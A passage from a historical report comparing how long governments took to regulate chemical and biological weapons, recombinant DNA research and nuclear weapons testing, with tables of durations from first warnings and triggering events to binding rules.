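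The convention took almost three more years to enter into force. It required 22 ratifications, including those of the three depositaries, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Senate committee that was holding up the Geneva Protocol in a dispute over tear gas in Vietnam also held up the convention. President Ford signed both ratifications on 22 January 1975. The Soviet Union and Britain ratified within six weeks, and the convention entered into force on 26 March.

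### Twenty more years for chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Those talks took more than two decades, and inspections were the main obstacle for much of that time. In 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union objected that such inspections would permit spying.

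Iraq was by then using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, as UN investigators confirmed in 1984. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, mostly civilians. The Protocol gave weak protection there because, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains, it implicitly excludes internal and civil conflicts. In January 1989, governments met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for an early conclusion to the negotiations.

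The decisive Soviet concession came before the attack on Halabja, the obvious triggering event. In August 1987, seven months before the attack, Moscow under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted mandatory short-notice inspections. Western governments then began to worry about inspectors at their own sensitive sites, and the final text lets a host country shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making the weapons. In May 1991, after a war with Iraq in which US troops had faced the threat of gas, Bush, now president, dropped the demand to keep a right of retaliation. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

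The end of the Cold War explains this sequence better than Halabja does. Iraq's attacks drew public attention to the danger and the talks, but four years of documented gas attacks on Iranian soldiers had not produced a treaty while the superpowers disagreed about inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became that country in October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States ratified it four days before that date. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified it in November 1997.

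The convention also deals with Viviani's problem of chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Zanders traces this "general purpose criterion", which the biological convention also uses, to technical committees of the League. Because of the criterion, negotiators have not had to amend the ban each time a chemist makes a new poison.

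### What inspections added

Each party to the chemical convention must declare its weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations, supervises destruction and visits civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of another party's territory, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

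Eight countries declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The convention gave them until 2007 to destroy the stocks, or until 2012 with an extension. The United States and Russia missed the later date. Destruction of the declared stockpiles ended on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition. This was 26 years after the convention entered into force and 108 years after Ypres.

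Undeclared weapons are harder to control than declared stockpiles, partly because the few grams needed for an assassination are easier to hide from inspectors than shells in a depot. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Syria nonetheless used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and that the other parties suspended some of its rights. Russia had already destroyed its whole declared stockpile under OPCW supervision when Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026. Britain linked them to the nerve agent used against a former spy in England in 2018 and to the suspected poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical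 Attacks* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

The biological convention did far worse in its first major test. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, soon after signing, and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

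In 1969, Nixon assured Americans that intelligence agencies would monitor other countries' programmes and that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise. For about fifteen years, those agencies missed most of the largest biological weapons effort in history. Wasil and colleagues argue that the episode shows the danger of relying on states to report on themselves.

Inspections explain only part of the difference between the treaties. The Cold War was over when the chemical convention took effect, and Russia and the United States both wanted to get rid of ageing, leaking stocks. Biological weapons are also harder to detect through inspections than chemical weapons. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a small sample, with equipment that vaccine makers also use, and can destroy the evidence quickly. OPCW-style inspections might have missed Biopreparat, although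 regular visits to its supposedly civilian sites would have made the deception much harder to keep up.

Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. His claim is hard to test, because the military drawbacks that made the weapons easy to ban would also have discouraged some states from building them.

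### Attempts to add verification, from 1995 to 2026

The parties began negotiating a protocol on verification in January 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. Inspections intrusive enough to catch a cheat would also reveal more to a competitor. The talks stopped in August 2001, after more than six years (Mathews 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*).

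The parties began a new effort in 2022, setting up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any one party can block a result. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and continued into 2026. By the end of its August session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

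That percentage overstates how much the parties have agreed, because agreement on any paragraph is provisional until they accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the passages on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

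The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a message that advances in AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

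Even if states adopted the draft, the convention would still lack a verification system. The draft would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, but on verification it mainly lists what further talks should cover. The report goes to a review conference in 2027, and the following conference is not due until 2032. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that an effective convention will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but think it is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

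### From ten years to more than a century

The table gives durations in years from the 1899 declaration, which was the official acknowledgement, and from two triggering events. No single publication counts as the first warning about chemical weapons, because people condemned poison in war long before chemists could supply it in bulk.

| Chemical weapons: rule and date | From the Hague declaration (29 July 1899) | From Ypres (22 April 1915) | From Halabja (16 March 1988) |
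|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration enters into force, 4 September 1900 | 1.1 | Rule came first | Rule came first |
| Treaty of Versailles enters into force, binding Germany, 10 January 1920 | 20.5 | 4.7 | Rule came first |
| Geneva Protocol signed, banning use, 17 June 1925 | 25.9 | 10.2 | Rule came first |
| Geneva Protocol enters into force, 8 February 1928 | 28.5 | 12.8 | Rule came first |
| Chemical Weapons Convention signed, 13 January 1993 | 93.5 | 77.7 | 4.8 |
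| Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force, 29 April 1997 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Destruction of declared stockpiles ends, 7 July 2023 | 123.9 | 108.2 | 35.3 |

After the gas attack at Ypres, it took 10 years to get a promise not to use gas and 82 years to get a ban on possessing it. The promise came sooner because states could agree not to strike first while keeping their weapons, and most of them did.

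For biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol was both the official acknowledgement of the hazard and the first rule, and no attack or accident set off the later negotiations. The second column of durations therefore starts from the British working paper, when serious work on a separate treaty began. Verification still has no binding rule, so its duration is counted to December 2026 and marked as censored.

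| Biological weapons: rule and date | From the Geneva Protocol (17 June 1925) | From the British working paper (6 August 1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol enters into force, banning use, 8 February 1928 | 2.6 | Rule came first |
| Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature, 10 April 1972 | 46.8 | 3.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention enters into force, banning possession, 26 March 1975 | 49.8 | 6.6 |
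| Binding system of verification | More than 101 | More than 58 |

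## Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, although nobody had yet been harmed by one. Scientists agreed on safety precautions seven months later, and the US government issued guidelines less than two years after the request. Binding law followed less evenly. One American city passed an ordinance in 1977, Britain introduced national regulations in 1978 and the European Community adopted directives in 1990, but the US Congress has never passed a general law on the research.

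### Moving genes between species

Biologists began making recombinant DNA in the early 1970s with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses by cutting up foreign DNA. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky ends", which join readily to DNA from any other organism cut in the same way. By 1973 researchers in California could insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the bacterium E. coli. The bacteria copied the foreign gene as they multiplied, and with the right gene they could make useful products such as insulin.

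Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a laboratory dish cancerous, into E. coli. The bacterium grows quickly and biologists knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory warned that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory staff. Many of the field's pioneers had trained as biochemists and did not know the routines that microbiologists use to avoid infection. Berg called off the experiment in early 1972, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

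### The moratorium

In June 1973, researchers at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire heard that they could now join DNA from almost any source. They voted to send a warning letter to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a narrow majority, to publish it. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that scientists might eventually create new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked the Academy to set up a study committee.

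Berg chaired that committee. Its members included several of the scientists who had developed the technique, and their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, explained how harm could occur. E. coli can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a gene added in the laboratory might spread through human, animal or plant populations. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

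- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The second type might increase the incidence of cancer. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had tested the hazards.

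The Berg letter counts as the first warning here because it described how hybrid DNA molecules could cause harm. Singer and Soll's letter, published in September 1973, had called the molecules potentially hazardous but did not explain how they could hurt anyone. Counting from that earlier letter would add ten months to every duration.

The moratorium was voluntary, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it. Governments also reacted quickly. Within a month Britain's research councils had set up a review, and the Medical Research Council had told its staff to comply with the moratorium. On 7 October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, established an advisory committee on recombinant DNA. Official acknowledgement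 came within weeks of the first warning, whereas for CFCs it took a year.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. They concluded in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

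The scientists described four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and incinerated or filtered the exhaust air. The scientists also proposed "biological barriers", bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought some experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or genes from highly dangerous pathogens, were too risky for any existing facility.

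The participants expected to be wrong about some of the risks and recognized that many might prove smaller than they feared. They wanted strict precautions at first, to be revised as evidence accumulated, and asked individual scientists to follow the recommendations until national bodies wrote their own codes.

### Guidelines with money behind them

NIH took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. The guidelines it issued on 23 June 1976 were stricter than the recommendations. They ranked physical precautions from P1 to P4 and biological barriers from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

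The guidelines governed NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company spending its own money had no duty to follow them. About 30 industry representatives met the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, three weeks before the guidelines came out. They hesitated to commit themselves, mainly because they wanted to protect commercial secrets (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981). Most companies later chose to comply.

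The guidelines were therefore not a binding rule by the definition used for the other cases. They still changed what most American researchers did, because NIH paid for the great majority of the work.

### The Cambridge ordinance

The first binding rule came from a city council. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest containment level, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. The city set up a citizens' review board, which heard 75 hours of testimony. The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The Economist's *One city’s concern* reported that the review delayed research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by seven months.

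On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to adopt the board's main proposals. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It banned experiments that NIH considered riskier than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. Laboratories also had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether their bacteria were reaching workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

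Cambridge could legislate in months because NIH had already written most of the technical rules. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, and the city later became a leading centre of biotechnology.

### Why Congress did not act

Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford soon after the NIH guidelines appeared, pointing out that any danger extended beyond federally funded laboratories. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies agreed, concluding that existing law could not adequately cover all recombinant DNA research and recommending new legislation.

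Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created a national commission to license laboratories. It would have allowed inspections, and violators could have lost their licences and been fined up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In the House, a simpler bill, H.R. 11192, replaced Representative Paul Rogers's bill in 1978. It would have applied the NIH safety standards to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000, while a commission studied what should come next. Fredrickson personally endorsed the plan. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that committees in each chamber approved their own bill, but neither bill reached a floor vote.

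The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the bills lost momentum in 1977. First, NIH had widened its advisory committee's membership and responsibilities. Scientists had also come to think the risks were smaller. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama reported that the weakened laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, posed no danger to people, and infectious-disease experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Finally, scientists lobbied hard against the bills and circulated reassuring findings, some still in draft.

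In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, House staff member Zimmerman put more blame on misunderstandings. By Zimmerman's account, many scientists feared repression, although nobody in the negotiations proposed safety standards other than NIH's, and legislators lost time on procedural amendments. Zimmerman was promoting the interim bill and had reason to play down the objections to it. But the point about standards matters because it means the bills would mainly have changed who had to comply and what happened to those who did not.

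In the spring of 1977, after local controversies had interrupted research, many scientists wanted Congress to set uniform national rules, but they then fought the Senate bill, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that part of the House bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Universities may have feared differing city ordinances more than regulation itself.

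The government could also have used an existing public health statute that let it make rules against the spread of communicable disease. Zimmerman thought this would work legally, but officials rejected it because they feared setting a precedent for regulating other activities. In June 1978 six senators, including Kennedy and Javits, accepted that legislation would probably fail and asked the administration to use its existing powers instead. Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would have required only that privately funded researchers notify the government of their work.

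### Britain used a law it already had

Britain's Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act five days after the Berg letter appeared, for unrelated reasons. From 1975 the Act required employers, including those running genetics laboratories, to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable. It also let ministers add specific regulations without a new statute.

A working party under Robert Williams recommended compulsory notification of the research, and an expert group began issuing guidance in 1976. The regulations took effect on 1 August 1978, four years after the Berg letter. A minister blamed the wait on "extensive consultation" (Hansard, 1978). Laboratories had already voluntarily notified the authorities of 100 experiments the year before (NZPA, *New rules for genetic biologists*).

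Notification showed inspectors where to go, which made it a stronger requirement than it sounds. *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, by Taylor, an official at the Health and Safety Executive, explains that inspectors could then use the expert group's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was meeting its general duties under the Act. Taylor adds that Britain had about ten years' experience of such rules before any other member of the European Community had a law on genetic modification. That slightly overstates the lead, since Denmark passed one in 1986.

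### From laboratories to fields and ports

The European Community adopted two directives on 23 April 1990 and gave its members until October 1991 to write them into national law. One covered "contained use" of modified micro-organisms in laboratories and factories. The other covered "deliberate release", such as planting a modified crop or selling its seeds. Researchers needed their own government's consent for a field trial, while an application to sell a product went to all the member states, any of which could object.

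Biologists had barely begun releasing modified organisms when the directives were drafted. Taylor dates the first trials to 1986 and compares what people knew about releases in 1990 with what they had known about laboratory work in 1976. The directive on releases came about four years after those first trials. However, the original NIH guidelines had already prohibited releases in 1976, so officials had recognized the danger a decade before the trials began.

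The first worldwide treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, dealt with trade. Negotiations on the protocol, which supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, largely because major crop exporters resisted controls on grain shipments. Governments adopted a compromise in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. An exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before first shipping living modified organisms, such as seeds, for release into the environment. Grain for food or animal feed faces lighter requirements. The United States, a leading producer of modified crops, is not a party.

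The Protocol exempts organisms intended for contained use from its consent procedure. It therefore does little about the gut bacteria that worried Berg's committee, so the 29 years it took to enter into force are a poor measure of how long the response to that danger took.

### Did self-regulation work?

In the National Library of Medicine's account, scientists regulated themselves, avoided harm and kept as much freedom as possible. The account is wrong that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law, because the Cambridge ordinance did. But evidence supports its broader argument. The feared epidemics did not happen, and NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from 1978 on. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with E. coli K-12, the bacterium used in about 80% of studies. A statute that was slow to amend might have kept needless restrictions in place for years.

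After the rules were loosened, researchers did vast numbers of recombinant DNA experiments without causing the epidemics that people had feared, so most of the work was probably never very dangerous. The good outcome therefore does not prove that the guidelines prevented a disaster, or that a similar system could control a larger hazard.

NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing funding, so they were not purely self-regulation. In 1982, after two members of the field had proposed a voluntary code, NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep the guidelines mandatory at institutions NIH funded. According to the National Academies, they eventually bound every institution that received any federal funding. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. However, no equivalent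 of NIH funds most commercial AI development, so AI companies' voluntary commitments are not backed by a similar threat of losing funding.

Critics see the same history as scientists keeping control of a public question. The organizers of Asilomar confined it to scientific issues, although a few invited lawyers raised wider ones. Kennedy complained that researchers were making public policy in private. NIH's first advisory committee had twelve members, all from biological fields, and some were doing the research they were to regulate. Forty-eight biologists signed a petition in August 1975 objecting that the committee's draft guidelines were weaker than the Asilomar standards and calling for its membership to be broadened.

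According to Peterson, people at the time also worried about deliberate misuse, including new biological weapons, and about who should decide which research to pursue. Laboratory precautions did not address either concern. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. Soviet scientists were then violating the convention by trying to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. NIH could not have stopped them, but their work shows how much danger lay outside laboratory safety, the question Asilomar had settled.

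The agenda was narrow, as the critics say, but political pressure did change the system without a statute. NIH's parent department held a public hearing in September 1978 and revised the guidelines that December. The new rules required at least a fifth of each institution's safety committee to come from outside the institution and represent the public. Fourteen new members joined the national committee, six of them non-biologists. The clearest loss from the bills' failure was legal authority over privately funded work.

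### The precedent fifty years later

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for an anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The organizers invited ethicists, lawyers and security specialists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules and might evade immune defences. They produced separate recommendations instead of one set of precautions. Inviting a wider range of people addressed one of the old criticisms of the original meeting, but probably also made a quick consensus harder.

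American policy still relies heavily on conditions attached to federal funding. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, such as work that makes a pathogen more infectious, until they had a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, and for proposed legislation wherever they lacked authority. Kennedy and Javits had already raised with Ford in 1976 the problem that funding rules did not cover such research.

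### From seven months to 29 years

The table measures time from the Berg letter. It has no column for a triggering event because no accident prompted the rules, and none for official acknowledgement because that came within three months. The count in the last row stops at December 2026 because the event had not happened by then.

| Step and date | Who had to comply | Years from first warning (26 July 1974) |
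|---|---|---|
| Asilomar recommendations, February 1975 | Nobody; voluntary | 0.6 |
| NIH guidelines issued, 23 June 1976 | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors; not a binding rule | 1.9 |
| Cambridge ordinance passed, 7 February 1977 | All laboratories in one city | 2.5 |
| UK regulations take effect, 1 August 1978 | All laboratories in Great Britain doing genetic manipulation | 4.0 |
| European Community directives adopted, 23 April 1990 | Member states, which had to pass national laws | 15.7 |
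| Cartagena Protocol adopted, 29 January 2000 | Nobody until entry into force | 25.5 |
| Cartagena Protocol enters into force, 11 September 2003 | States that had ratified it | 29.1 |
| US statute covering recombinant DNA research regardless of funding | None passed | More than 52 |

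## Nuclear weapons testing

Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments before anyone was hurt, but governments began to discuss stopping nuclear weapons tests only after the tests had made islanders and fishermen ill. The first treaty against testing entered into force in October 1963, 9.6 years after the accident that made fallout a worldwide political issue and 18.2 years after the first nuclear explosion. It still allowed underground tests. A treaty against all nuclear explosions has been open for signature since 1996 but is not yet in force.

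### How fallout crosses borders

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. These lighter atoms begin as vapour in the fireball and condense into particles as the cloud rises and cools. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, which makes heavier particles that mostly land downwind within a day. Finer debris travels much further. A small bomb leaves most of it in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out over weeks. A large hydrogen bomb pushes it into the stratosphere, above the rain, and it may come down a year or more later, thousands of kilometres away.

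Two of the products caused particular worry. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but in that time it can pass from grass to cows' milk and collect in a child's thyroid. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half, and the body stores it in bones and teeth because it behaves like calcium.

People far from the test sites each received only a small dose of radiation, and scientists disagreed about whether such doses did any harm. A tiny dose given to billions of people would cause thousands of deaths if the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however low, but might cause none if doses below some threshold are harmless. The chemist Linus Pauling believed the risk was proportional and campaigned for a ban, while the physicist Edward Teller thought the danger from fallout was negligible and wanted tests to continue. No one could identify individual victims of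 worldwide fallout, because the cancers it causes look like any others.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

The first nuclear explosion, the American Trinity test of 16 July 1945, showed how far debris could travel. Debris fell on cattle in New Mexico and burned their hides. Some of it reached an Indiana paper mill and got into cardboard, which fogged the film Eastman Kodak packed in it.

Even earlier, in March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had warned the British government that wind could carry a bomb's radioactivity for miles and kill people in its path. Their memorandum was secret, so it does not count as the first published warning, and no single later publication clearly does. This section therefore uses the Trinity test as the early starting point, although the test marks when the hazard began rather than when the public could have known of it.

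The triggering event was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons (million tons of TNT equivalent), but it reached 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would contribute almost nothing fed the reaction. The fireball vaporized coral, and white ash fell for hours on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, over 150 kilometres to the east. American forces evacuated the islanders two days later, after many had developed burns and nausea. Most of those exposed as young children later had thyroid growths.

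The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members had radiation sickness by the time they reached port on 14 March, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Japanese officials found contaminated tuna on other boats too, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

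On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions. He suggested that governments could stop testing at once, without first agreeing how to eliminate the weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, initially played down the accident. In a February 1955 report, it acknowledged that fallout had endangered life over about 18,000 square kilometres. Counting from that report rather than the explosion would shorten the durations by almost a year.

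### The moratorium of 1958

For several years, the nuclear powers did not take up Nehru's idea of a separate agreement. According to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, the Soviet Union initially proposed a test ban as part of a wider disarmament agreement. Western governments also linked the two, so the ban made no progress while the disarmament talks were stalled.

Both sides loosened that link in 1958 by taking up the technical question of whether a country could test in secret. Scientists from East and West met in Geneva that July and August and agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could monitor the world for explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Tests in the air were easy to detect because aircraft could collect their debris outside the tester's borders. Underground tests produced only tremors, which resemble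 those of small earthquakes.

The scientists hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If the signal was too weak to show the difference, inspectors would have to visit the site.

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations on a permanent ban on nuclear tests. The Americans and British stopped testing that day, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. No treaty required the moratorium.

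The technical agreement soon weakened. In January 1959 American officials presented data from their latest underground tests, which suggested that the system could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons. American scientists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. (An experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.) These findings were real science, but they also helped people who opposed a ban for other reasons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium. By 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, wanted to resume testing because they thought the pause was delaying weapons development and endangering the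 country, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium first, on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. It had plainly prepared for months, since it carried out more than fifty tests before the year ended, including a 50-megaton explosion that remains the largest ever. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, underground at first and in the air the following April. The nuclear powers exploded about 178 devices in 1962, more than in any other year. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm at this new fallout with finally forcing governments to negotiate, although they had been negotiating since 1958. The alarm made another failure more politically damaging.

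### Seven inspections or three

The dispute over a comprehensive ban narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In 1960 the United States had asked for 20 visits a year. The Soviet government considered the visits a cover for spying, and in 1961 it withdrew its earlier offer of three.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections a year. A conversation between an American and a Soviet negotiator had led him to believe that Kennedy would accept that number, but the American remembered saying eight to ten. The United States came down to seven, Khrushchev felt deceived, and the talks stalled again.

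A compromise on five inspections a year might not have saved the comprehensive ban. The two sides had never settled how large an area inspectors could search or how they would travel. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any number that Moscow would accept. The Cuban missile crisis made leaders more willing to agree, but it did nothing to resolve the dispute over inspections.

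### Ten days in Moscow

A ban limited to tests that could be detected from outside the country avoided the need for on-site inspections. Eisenhower suggested this in 1959, and the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both, but accepted the idea on 2 July 1963. By then the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed any such deal, so it had less reason to refuse one to protect their alliance.

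American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow from 15 to 25 July. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that they could not agree on verification, but this did not delay them because a ban limited to tests in the air, in space and under water needed no inspectors. They worked from the previous year's Western draft. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return for a clause that let a state withdraw. The final bargaining was short because most of the text already existed, as with the Geneva Protocol in 1925.

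The three foreign ministers, Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Americans usually call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. Only the three original parties had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after they signed it.

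The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A state may test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves its territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

### Testing moved underground

Most nuclear testing took place after the treaty. Governments carried out just under 600 test explosions before they signed it and have carried out more than 1,400 since, the great majority underground. The Joint Chiefs had made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, so the later increase was one of the political concessions made to secure the treaty. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

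The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the arms race but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. This is plausible for a poor country, which would have to dig deep shafts and measure an explosion through rock. France and China could afford to test underground but did not sign, and they exploded more than 60 devices in the air after 1963, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

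The treaty worked well against fallout. The average person's radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at roughly 5% of the dose from natural sources, and has since fallen far below 1%. The lag therefore depends on which hazard one means. Governments took less than ten years after Castle Bravo to deal with most of the fallout. But Nehru also wanted to stop the development of new weapons, and no treaty in force yet bans all the tests used to develop them. As with the American aerosol ban, governments first gave up the uses they could most easily replace.

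### A signed limit that waited sixteen years

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. That was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so most tests could continue. The US Senate took no action on the treaty for years. Michael Krepon recalls, in an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, that arguments over Soviet cheating stalled it there during the Reagan administration.

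Part of the argument was over how to estimate the size of Soviet tests. American analysts used the strength of the tremors and a formula based on explosions in Nevada. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal at a distant station than an equal one in Nevada. The formula therefore overestimated the size of tests at that site, which accounted for some of the apparent violations.

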